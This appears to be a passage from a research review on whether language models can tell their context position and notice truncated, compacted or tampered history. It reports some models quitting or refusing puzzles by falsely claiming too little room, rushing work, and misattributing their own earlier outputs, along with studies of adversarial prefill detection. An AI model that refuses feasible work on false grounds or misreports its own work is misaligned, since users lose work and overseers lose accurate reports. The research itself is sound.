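Models that cited length more often were not consistently less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash cited length in the smallest share of its failures but had the lowest accuracy. Sonnet 4.5, which rushed its work in Cognition's agent, cited length in only about one in nine of its failures. However, Cognition's agent was deep into its context window and could probably see a token count.

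Many of Sonnet 3.7's flagged failures may be correct judgements. Going by the accuracies above, the 12-disk puzzle accounts for 35 per cent of its failures. Igbinedion and colleagues report that the model refused nearly all of the hardest problems, so these refusals could make up almost half of its flagged failures.

The judge was also unreliable. Three people labelled 50 of the reasoning traces, and a panel of six judge models disagreed with them often, flagging 21.2 per cent of the traces that they had cleared and missing 20.0 per cent of those they had marked. The people didn't agree well either, with a kappa of 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the panel's error rates applied to every model, the true share of failures with such a statement would be

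(f − 0.212) / (1 − 0.212 − 0.200),

where f is the flagged share. This gives 89 per cent for Sonnet 3.7, 77 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 35 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. For the other three it gives a negative number, so their flags could all be mistakes. The correction is rough, because Gemini's 5.1 per cent shows that the false-positive rate can't be 21 per cent for every model, and the main results appear to come from a single judge. The high rates for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 are nevertheless too large for judging errors of this size to explain.

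### Counting tokens after the fact

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. After each run, they pasted the finished solution into a new prompt, asked the same model how many tokens it contained, and calculated

T = estimated tokens / actual tokens.

Estimates were 24 per cent too high on average for flagged runs and 19 per cent too low for the rest.

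The model made these counts with the text in front of it, so they don't measure how well it could estimate the length before it started, when it would have had to decide whether to attempt the full answer. The paper calls the procedure "calibration", but a model could predict the length of a 1,023-move answer accurately and still miscount it afterwards.

Differences in answer length could produce the same result. If a model's estimates vary less than the real lengths do, as they would if it kept returning to the few familiar figures that Shao and colleagues observed, it might put a 500-token answer at 620 tokens (24 per cent too high) and a 5,000-token answer at 4,050 (19 per cent too low). A model that gives up leaves a short answer, so overestimates would tend to follow giving up, whatever had caused it. It is also unclear which length a model would estimate when an answer is incomplete.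 The prompt asks for the tokens "required to output the solution", so a model shown 50 moves and a note that the pattern continues might estimate the whole list. Comparing flagged and unflagged answers of equal length would help, but the paper doesn't do this.

Even a genuine forecast that was 24 per cent too high would seldom justify giving up. At 12 disks, the forecast would be about 66,000 tokens instead of 53,235, just over the caps of DeepSeek R1, Kimi and Gemini. At 10 disks, it would be about 16,500 tokens, little more than a quarter of a 60,000-token cap. A model that refuses the 10-disk puzzle for lack of room must either overestimate the answer's length by far more than 24 per cent or be wrong about its limit.

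### Lower accuracy and longer answers

To compare like with like, Igbinedion and colleagues fitted a regression,

accuracy = α + βC + μ(model) + γ(disks) + ε,

where C marks a flagged run, μ and γ allow for differences between models and puzzle sizes, and ε is what remains. β came out at −0.153, so flagged runs were 15.3 percentage points less accurate than other runs by similar models on puzzles of the same size. Its standard error of 0.026 gives a range of about 10 to 20 points.

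A run that gives up can't be correct, which builds in part of this gap. Suppose a fraction q of flagged runs stop without a full answer, and the rest are as accurate as unflagged runs, with accuracy A. The gap is then

A − (1 − q)A = qA.

If A is 61 per cent, which is o4-mini's accuracy on 8 disks, the model would have to stop in one of every four flagged runs to produce a gap of 15 points. The gap does not show whether those runs would have succeeded if the model had continued.

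Most of the models that gave up on the larger puzzles probably wouldn't have solved them anyway. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, its chance of a perfect solution is that probability raised to the number of moves. Sonnet 3.7 solved 74 per cent of the 7-disk puzzles, which implies about 99.8 per cent accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would be expected to solve 55 per cent of puzzles with 8 disks, 9 per cent with 10 and almost none with 12, compared with the reported 41, 8 and 0 per cent. Giving up may have lowered its score at 8 disks, but could hardly have lowered it at 10 or 12.

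The paper's accuracies are reliable enough only for rough calculations like this one. Each success in 30 runs adds 3.3 percentage points, so 30 runs can't produce values such as 2 or 99 per cent. The accuracies also imply about 1,090 correct answers among all 1,620 runs. Excluding the 35 unusable runs would leave more than 1,050 correct answers even if all 35 had been correct, but the regression on correct answers includes only 1,007.

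Among correct answers, flagged runs used 2,323 more tokens than the regression's baseline of about 4,300, an increase of 54 per cent. Igbinedion and colleagues infer that worrying about limits makes models less efficient. But if the count includes the reasoning, as the term "completion tokens" suggests, longer reasoning could equally be the cause, since it gives a model more opportunities to remark that the answer is long. A model that has lost track of the disks might also make such a remark and fail, without the remark causing the failure.

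Changing the stated token limit would test whether doubts about having enough tokens cause the failures, or whether failing leads models to cite the limit. An experimenter could give the same 10-disk puzzle with a stated output cap of 60,000 tokens in some runs and 600,000 in others, without changing the real cap. If the doubts cause the failures, models given the larger number should cite the limit less often and be more accurate.

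### Training a model not to cite length

Igbinedion and colleagues did intervene in another way, by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on reasoning from several models that had solved the puzzle without citing length. They trained it only on the reasoning, not the list of moves. They trained a control model on the same amount of data from all correct solutions, including those in which a model had cited length. Both models were trained on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested on puzzles with odd numbers. The researchers also tested both on finding the shortest path through a grid with obstacles, a task that was not part of the fine-tuning.

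| Problems solved out of 30 | Original model | Trained without complaints | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 5 × 5 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Grid, 7 × 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 9 × 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the Tower of Hanoi, the filtered training led to three more correct solutions out of 90, which could easily be chance. At 7 disks, the rate of flagged statements fell from 63 to 34 per cent, but correct solutions rose only from one to two. If these statements had been holding back a model that could solve the puzzle, far more of the new attempts should have succeeded. According to the paper, the trained model now reaches its real limits, reasoning for up to 38,000 tokens and still getting the wrong answer.

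The original model was nonetheless wrong when it complained about length, since 127 moves take only about 1,650 tokens. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a model can claim to lack room when it has enough.

The filter seems to matter most at 5 disks, where the control solved 14 problems and the filtered model 25. But removing examples with complaints also changed the training data in other ways. Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 complained often, so if both were among the teachers, the filter would have removed more of their examples than of the others'. It would also have removed longer examples, if correct solutions with complaints were longer here too. Either change could have helped the student. On the 5 × 5 grids, where the improvement was largest, the control gained six solutions and the filtered model eight, so most of the transfer happened without the filter.

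The six original models also attempted 240 grid problems each. Flagged runs were again less accurate. However, correct flagged answers were shorter than unflagged ones, which is the reverse of the Hanoi result, although the paper describes the two patterns as alike. The paper also gives a puzzling estimate of the length needed, 4n³ tokens for an n × n grid, or 6,912 for the largest, which assumes that the model redraws the grid after every move. The prompt asks only for lines such as "Move UP", and 24 of those take perhaps 100 tokens.

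### An earlier dispute over the same puzzle

Researchers had already argued over whether token limits explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi. In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles at increasing sizes, allowing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at around 8 disks. The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the collapse they began to use fewer, although they were well below the limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

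*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, replied that the models had run out of tokens. The first version assumed that a model would rewrite the whole list of moves at each step, so that the text grew with the square of the number of moves. Under that assumption, a 64,000-token limit allowed only 6 or 7 disks, close to the observed collapse. Other commenters pointed out that models don't do this. The revised version assumed a single list with 10 tokens per move, which needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 2,550 for 8. Since the limit then couldn't explain the collapse, Lawsen suggested that models may be "poorly calibrated about their own context length capabilities" and stop too soon.

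Lawsen's evidence for this was one model output, posted on Twitter, that broke off "to avoid making this too long". The model did not mention a limit there and might only have been keeping its answer short. Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, but from too few trials for firm conclusions. This result shows that the models knew the method, but does not explain why they failed to carry it out step by step. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later described his comment on the original paper as a joke full of errors.

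Chan (2025) provides better evidence in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, having repeated the Hanoi experiment and read the outputs. With 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it. Claude Opus 4 often refused to solve the 10-disk puzzle, calling it tedious and error-prone. Chan considers this good judgement about a long mechanical task, and it would explain why the models think less about larger puzzles.

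In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and answered that the errors come too early for token limits to matter. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, and with 10 disks within the first 100 or so of 1,023. At 10 tokens per move, that is 400 to 1,000 tokens into the answer. This rules out the explanation that the models work correctly until they run out of room, but not Chan's account, because a model that stops working carefully before it writes the list will also make early mistakes. However, Chan saw this behaviour only with 9 or more disks, and accuracy had already begun to collapse at 7 or 8.

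### Solving the puzzle in short pieces

If models fail because the whole answer looks too long, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, with ten trials for each size from 3 to 10 disks. Each request gave the current arrangement of disks and asked for a fixed number of further moves. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, and it used fewer tokens per request on puzzles it couldn't solve. Each answer was short, so a shortage of output tokens can't explain that drop. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves, they struggled from 4 disks on and often moved back and forth without progress.

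In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a tool that returned the new state and blocked illegal moves. Both models collapsed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole solution in one go, and they often fell into loops. None of the answers written in one go reached the 30,000-token cap. Su and colleagues ran each test only once.

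Working in pieces also makes the task harder, because a model that starts in the middle has to work out from the arrangement of the disks which stage of the solution it has reached. A model that writes the whole list can follow a familiar pattern from the first move. This added difficulty could hide some benefit from the shorter answers, but probably not enough for length to have been the main obstacle at 8 disks.

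*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models had to write the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle, always from the same starting point. The prompt included the algorithm, and the disks were relabelled at random so that models couldn't recite a known solution. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. Either small errors or a growing tendency to stop early would produce this result, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between them.

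Larger windows don't seem to have removed the problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, which has a 400,000-token window, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which has a window of just over a million tokens. The paper attributes sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to models losing track of the puzzle's state once the solution becomes too long.

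## Whether models notice omitted, truncated or compacted text

A model cannot determine from its position in the context window alone whether earlier text has been removed. Suppose a coding agent has a history of 180,000 tokens, and its harness compacts it to 12,000. The harness keeps 4,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions and the latest 5,000 tokens of work, and replaces the other 171,000 tokens with a 3,000-token summary. The model processes the compacted text afresh and numbers its tokens from the new start, so the last token moves from position 180,000 to 12,000. An agent that reports 12,000 is right about its position, but the position would be the same in a 12,000-token history from which nothing had been removed.

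The network contains no trace of text that has been removed from the context, because its activations depend only on the tokens still there. If 12,000 tokens remain, for example, the model performs the same computation as it would if someone had typed those tokens to start a new job. A correct report that text is missing must therefore rest on cues in the remaining text.

Such cues are often available. A heading may identify the summary, or the user may ask for "the second option you listed" when the context contains no list. Test runs may be numbered 1, 2 and 9. The harness may have left a placeholder where a file used to be. A budget signal can also help if the summary includes an old count of 180,000 tokens and the next update gives 12,000. But if the harness truncates the context between two finished tasks, the remaining text may read like a complete conversation.

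This argument fails if the server doesn't reprocess the surviving text. Servers cache the keys and values they have computed. After an edit in the middle of a context, they normally reuse the cache up to the edit and recompute everything after it. Shao and colleagues built an alternative, Suffix Cache Reuse, that keeps the cached entries of all surviving tokens and computes only the new ones. This reduced the server's computation by 35 per cent without lowering task performance. The model computed the old entries while it could still attend to the deleted text, so they may contain information about it, which Shao and colleagues think can sometimes help. A model served this way could in principle detect a deletion that left no visible cue, but good task performance doesn't show that it did, so this would need a separate test.

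### Finding a gap with both versions in view

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier version of the problem. Models were given an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and were asked for the missing lines. In the poetry task, the prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation. The other tasks use number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The 4,302 problems average about 5,000 tokens, including both versions of the document.

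The score combines precision P, the share of the listed lines that were really missing, with recall R, the share of the missing lines that the model listed:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model that listed every line of the original would have perfect recall but only 10 per cent precision, giving it a score of about 18 per cent.

| F1 score (%) | Average | Numbers | Poetry | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
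| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 71.2 | 95.4 | 87.3 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 69.6 | 96.0 | 72.7 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 91.4 | 73.5 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 54.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 58.7 | 32.8 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 45.0 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 21.9 | 4.9 | 17.3 |

Fu and colleagues were surprised that scores fell when fewer lines were missing. They suggest that consecutive missing lines are easier to reproduce than scattered ones. The scoring method also contributes to the drop, because a model that listed every line would score 67 per cent if half the lines were missing and 18 per cent if a tenth were.

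Models found inserted text much more easily than deleted text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick scored about 99.5 per cent on poetry and at least 86.2 per cent on pull requests. Their scores for deletions were about 57 points lower on average. The choice of lines probably accounts for part of this gap, because a sentence from Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a program even without the original, while a deleted line of verse is much like the lines around it. Lines from another poem by the same poet would have made a fairer comparison.

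Fu and colleagues propose that models miss omissions because deleted text leaves no keys for an attention query to match. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line" in angle brackets. The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. Marking the gaps with a row of ten underscores helped somewhat less.

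The improvement is consistent with the proposed explanation, but the marker also shows where the gaps are, so it would help just as much if models failed because they lost their place while comparing two long texts. Attention can also register an absence when the model has a specific line to match. If a line of the original has no match in the copy, the attention head comparing them has to put its weight elsewhere, for example on the start token. Later layers could learn to treat that as a sign that the line is missing.

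Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.4 per cent on AbsenceBench's number sequences with thinking off and no markers where numbers had been removed, so a transformer can find gaps well in at least some kinds of text. The benchmark's website, *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still shows the original 2025 ranking, so it isn't clear how well newer models would do.

Thinking raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per problem. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing out the original again to compare it with the copy, which an agent can't do if its harness has deleted the original.

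### Finding a gap without the original

When text is truncated in ordinary use, the model sees only the shortened version. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their test may overestimate how well models would notice omissions in that setting. Research on models as reviewers gives some idea of the difference between the test and ordinary use.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests whether models can find errors planted in lists of acceptable answers. Some lists contain a wrong item and others lack a correct one, and the model has no complete list to compare them with. On one type of list, a frontier model caught wrong items at a rate 28 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, but for missing items the margin was 4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. On lists of words, the margin for missing items was −26 points, because the model proposed additions to complete lists more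 often than it recovered missing items.

The raw detection rates hid most of this, making the frontier model look only 1.4 to 1.5 times better at catching additions than omissions, compared with six to seven times for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The same problem arises when someone asks a model whether part of a conversation is missing. A "yes" after a truncation is evidence that the model noticed only if it usually answers "no" about complete conversations.

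*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in a study of clinical notes. A panel checked errors that had been flagged in the notes. It upheld 32.2 per cent of the alleged wrong doses and 24.6 per cent of the alleged fabrications, but only 6.1 per cent of the alleged omissions. The paper points out that placeholders can't help a reviewer here, because anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission. A harness that cuts text, however, can put a placeholder where the text was.

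### Earlier turns that the model did not write

Researchers have also tested whether models notice changes to their own earlier words. The client resends the conversation history with each call, so it can include replies that the model never gave. It can also write the start of a new reply for the model to continue, which developers call prefilling.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) began with harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. Then they inserted arguments for the other option into the model's thinking, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. In a follow-up message, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted.

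Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions and never flagged untouched text. It did best on altered thinking and worst on complete earlier turns, which of the three kinds of insertion most resemble a harness rewriting the history. In 28 per cent of the trials with a false earlier turn, the model returned to its usual preference without identifying the turn as foreign. It could do this simply by answering the question again, so such a reversal is weak evidence that a model has noticed tampering.

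Detection depended heavily on the prompt. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95 per cent of the insertions in its thinking. Warning models in advance also increased detection, but it made them more likely to deny having written their own text.

Style was an important cue. Anthropic's models flagged inserted thinking much more often when a different model had rephrased it. In transcripts of programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own. Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all of the attempts, including most of its own successful ones. The testing software had added hidden formatting tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its judgement, and its answers changed when Wang and colleagues removed them. A harness that reformats old messages could similarly make a model less likely to recognize its own text.

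In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models how likely it was that a given turn had been replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, and would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 per cent of the time. But when the models were only asked to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. This matters for deployed agents because users rarely ask an agent whether its history is intact.

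Whether a model appears to notice inserted text can depend on how the question is worded. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open models on replies whose openings had been written for them, looking at cases where the inserted opening had changed the model's response. When asked whether they had meant to give these replies, the models described an average of 25.3 per cent as intended. Qwen3-14B described 13 per cent of them as intended, compared with 87 per cent of its natural replies, so it could tell the two apart fairly well. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the response, it almost always answered no for both kinds, so this question alone would have suggested that it had noticed nothing.

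### Comparing a reply with an earlier intention

A model may recognise a reply it didn't write by comparing it with what it was going to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this using 50 random pairs of a sentence and an unrelated word, such as "bread". The researchers prefilled the word as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically answered that it was an accident. When the researchers repeated the test, they added a vector for the word's concept to the model's activations at the earlier sentence. The model then tended to accept the word as intentional, although the visible text was the same. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on rereading the conversation.

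*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) traced a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers used eight pairs of prompts, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis", and had the model answer and then report whether the start of its answer had been prefilled. When the model freely chose a food, it correctly reported no prefill. They then replaced the cached keys and values for the user's message with those from the haggis prompt. The stored intention no longer matched the answer, and the model wrongly reported a prefill. They could produce this error in all eight pairs.

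The researchers could also hide a real prefill from the model. In five pairs where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model's probability of reporting one was between 0.56 and 0.99. After the researchers replaced the cached intention with one that matched the prefill, the probability fell below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to compare the prefill with its cached intention only when it is about to report.

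Both experiments left the user's message in the context, so the model could compare its intended reply with the actual one. Compaction often removes both the message and the reply. If a summary wrongly lists a rejected database as the agent's choice, the agent can no longer check that claim against its original reasoning and would have to notice a conflict with the remaining text. A deleted turn is even harder to detect this way because it leaves no text that the model could recognize as not its own.

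Models can also react to unfamiliar text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey found that the models they tested were three to four times less uncertain about the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing other text. This effect appears to have a different mechanism from the explicit reports. When G. and Lindsey transferred only the part of the cache replacement that overlapped with the model's representations of surprise and uncertainty, the model's verdict on the prefill didn't change. A summary written by another model could therefore affect how an agent works even if the agent gives no sign of noticing. G. and Lindsey did not test agents whose contexts mix their own text with files and tool output.

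### What the harness leaves in place

Whether an agent has a cue that text is missing depends largely on its harness. Anthropic's context editing clears old tool calls and results as the context approaches its limit. Anthropic reports that in a 100-turn web search test, context editing cut token use by 84 per cent and let agents finish jobs that would otherwise have run out of context. Its announcement doesn't specify whether a marker replaces the cleared results. VISTA, a harness by Xu and colleagues, leaves a summary and file path for each archived block, so the agent can tell that something is gone and where to find it.

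Models that edit their own context write their own markers for the text they remove. In one example from Shao and colleagues, the model replaced old search results with the query and the words "No relevant results", which preserved its conclusion without the evidence. If the model had overlooked a relevant result, it could discover the mistake in later turns only by searching again. In another example, it replaced long results with the query alone, which showed that it had searched but not what it had found.

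Earlier thinking often disappears without a marker. According to the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Context windows*, the API removes thinking from previous turns before Claude processes the next user message. If the first message is 2,000 tokens long, Claude thinks for 9,000 tokens and answers in 1,000, and the user replies with 500, the conversation then contains 3,500 tokens instead of 12,500. If the user asks why Claude chose a particular approach, Claude has to infer the reason from its earlier answer, and nothing in the context shows how much reasoning preceded that answer.

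While Claude is using tools, the client must return the thinking unaltered along with the tool results. The API checks a cryptographic signature and rejects any modified block, so the model doesn't have to detect the tampering. The signature doesn't guard against removal, however, and developers may delete the thinking themselves once the tool use is complete and the user has sent a new message.

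Whether a model's earlier thinking stays in its context depends on the model and the interface. The Claude API keeps it for Claude Opus 4.5 but strips it for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Shao and colleagues note that earlier reasoning is also lost with Qwen3.6-27B's default chat template, and when developers use GPT-5.6 Sol through the stateless Chat Completions API. A test that asks a model to recall its reasoning must therefore record what the server passed to the model. Otherwise, deleted reasoning could be mistaken for forgetting, as happened when a Claude Code bug repeatedly cleared Claude's old thinking.

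### Errors that enter through the summary

Shao and colleagues found that compaction by summary sometimes lost information and sometimes invented it. They tested GPT-5.4 on ContextBench, a set of simple tasks that require little reasoning or outside knowledge. In one task, the model must keep certain details word for word while more text arrives. In another, it must maintain a Sudoku board as the user sends moves. The model had a context limit of 32,000 tokens and received up to 24 times that much input, or about 768,000 tokens.

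Repeated compaction makes such errors more likely, because each summary is based partly on the last one. If each compaction had a 95 per cent chance of preserving a given detail, the detail would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty compactions. Sonnet 4.5's incomplete notes to itself in Devin had a similar weakness.

A model can catch some of these errors later. If a summary puts two sevens in one row of a Sudoku board, the model can see that something is wrong, because the rules forbid repeats. But if the summary changes a server's port number from 8443 to 8434, the new number looks as plausible as the old one. The model may use it with full confidence, and would need the original file or transcript to find the mistake.

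When a model gives a wrong answer after compaction, it may have repeated a false detail from the summary or made up a detail that the summary omitted. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which. The second case tests more directly whether a model notices missing text. An experimenter could start with an accurate summary, delete one detail, and ask the model for it. The model might reply that the detail isn't in its context, look it up in a file, or give a confident guess. Asking the same question with the detail left in would show whether a model that reports a gap does so only when there is one.

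## How to tell inference from cues apart from access to position

A model that gives its position as "about 100,000 tokens" may have read a message about its token budget, estimated the position from other cues in the text, or used an internal representation of position. Whether any of these counts as introspection (knowledge of one's own internal states) depends on how the term is defined, which researchers disagree about.

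### Three definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use the least demanding definition of introspection. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their example is sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the model inferred the temperature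 from it. They don't accept a Gemini model's account of composing a poem, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, because the model was probably imitating human writers.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this counts too much as introspection. A man who is shown a thermometer reading taken while he slept can correctly report that he has a fever, but not by introspection. They require privileged access, meaning that the process must be more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. When they repeated the sampling temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models, the models nearly always answered "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. The models were also no better at judging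 their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey sets out four criteria:

1. *Accuracy.* The description of the internal state is correct.
2. *Grounding.* The description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. *Internality.* The influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
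4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model internally registers a fact about its state and doesn't merely translate the state into words.

The fourth criterion excludes a model that says "I am thinking about love" only because someone has stimulated the neurons that favour the word "love". Lindsey injected vectors for concepts into the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey considers this support for the fourth criterion, though only indirect, because answering "yes, I notice something" takes a step beyond saying the injected word.

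Two replies question how much the models had detected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The models often detected an injection but misidentified the concept, and 75 per cent of the wrong concepts Qwen3-235B named were "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that used the prompt to push a model towards a concept and left its activations alone. Four open models often reported these as injections too, which suggests they had detected something unusual rather than an intervention on their activations.

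Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection requires both privileged access and a second-order representation, which is a representation about another representation. Privileged access isn't enough because every computation in a language model uses its internal states, including ordinary judgements of whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls those judgements introspection.

### Position is public

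These definitions don't fit position well. In the temperature example, the setting affects the text and the text affects the report, so the state is part of the causal chain. With position, the length of the text affects both the network's internal representation of position and the visible cues, and a model can estimate its position from the cues without using the representation. If the "internal state" is that representation, a correct guess from cues doesn't meet even Comșa and Shanahan's definition.

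Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this kind of shortcut a causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to report the activation of one of its own neurons. On ordinary text, the reports matched the real values well. When they replaced the activation with another value, the reports often did not follow the change, and reports on neurons in late layers were mostly at chance level. The model had learned to predict the activation from other information. When they also trained it on replaced values, its reports followed the neuron much more closely.

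The stricter definitions exclude position almost automatically. Anyone with the text and the right tokenizer can count the tokens exactly, with far less computation than running the model takes, and no report can be more reliable than an exact count. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test called strict privileged access. A quantity qualifies only if the model can access it through its internal states and an observer who knows the input and output texts can't reliably recover it. An ordinary report of position could never qualify, even if it came entirely from an internal counter.

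Thinking tokens hidden from the user give the model more private evidence of its position. Suppose a prompt is 2,000 tokens long, the model thinks for 9,000 and its answer takes 300. The model finishes its answer at position 11,300, but a user who sees only the prompt and the answer can count only 2,300 tokens. An accurate report of that position would contain information that the user couldn't get from the visible text. It still wouldn't establish access to position, because the model can look back over its thinking and judge its length from cues. Comșa and Shanahan would accept hidden reasoning of this kind as part of introspection. The thinking is also only relatively private, since the operator may be able to read it and many APIs report how many tokens it took.

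Suffix Cache Reuse, a method by Shao and colleagues, keeps old activations after part of the context is deleted, so the model may have information that someone reading all the remaining text would not. An experimenter could test this by asking how many tokens originally preceded a surviving sentence. If the remaining text contained no hints, such as numbered turns, a correct answer would require some internal trace of the original position.

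A network's representation of its position can be wrong, and an outside reader can't detect the error from the text alone. An experimenter can create such an error deliberately. If the text is 100,000 tokens long but the network represents its position as 20,000, an outside reader will answer 100,000, and a model with access to that representation will answer something nearer 20,000.

### Five tests and their predictions

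In each test, the experimenter asks the model for its position rather than the remaining context, so a wrong belief about the context limit can't affect the answer. The model starts at position 100,000. The predictions assume that it relies on a single source of information about its position, although a real model may combine several.

| Test | Model reads a budget signal | Model infers from visible cues | Model has positional access |
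|---|---|---|---|
| *False budget signal:* the text stays the same, but the signal gives 40,000 tokens used | Answers about 40,000 | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
| *Equal tokens, different look:* two texts of 100,000 tokens, one with twice as many characters | Same answer if both carry the same signal | Higher answer for the text that looks longer | Same answer for both |
| *Uniform index shift:* every position index rises by 50,000 | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same in a standard RoPE model |
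| *Transplant:* the positional part of the activations comes from a 20,000-token prompt | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | Answer moves towards 20,000 |
| *Second model:* another model reads the same text | Both do equally well | Both do about equally well | Both may do about equally well |

Only the second and fourth rows separate cues from positional access, and the second does so imperfectly. No one appears to have published any of the five in full with the position a model reports as the outcome, though several experiments come close.

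### False signals and misleading lengths

A false budget signal shows how far a model relies on the number it can read. If the model answers b without a signal and a with one that gives s, the weight it puts on the signal is

w = (b − a) / (b − s).

For example, if the model answers 80,000 without a signal and 50,000 when the signal gives 40,000, w is 0.75. The formula uses the model's own earlier answer, not the true position, because that answer may be wrong. If the model rejects a very implausible signal, such as 500 when the context is 100,000 tokens long, it must have some other basis for its estimate, which could be either cues or positional access.

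In Cognition's trial with Devin, the budget signal probably gave a limit far above the real cap, but Cognition observed whether the model rushed and didn't ask the model for its position. Shao and colleagues inserted true token counts into their inputs, and the sizes in Xu and colleagues' ledger were also true. Either experiment could be run with false numbers after a small change.

Ordinary books are suitable texts for the second test. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that they range from about 2.4 to 5.5 bytes per token (in English text, a byte is roughly one character). The ratio is almost constant within a book, so an experimenter can choose passages of any length. At those extremes, 100,000 tokens would take up 240,000 bytes in one book and 550,000 in another. A model that assumed four characters per token would estimate 60,000 tokens for the first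 and about 137,500 for the second. A model with positional access should give similar answers for both, even if both are wrong.

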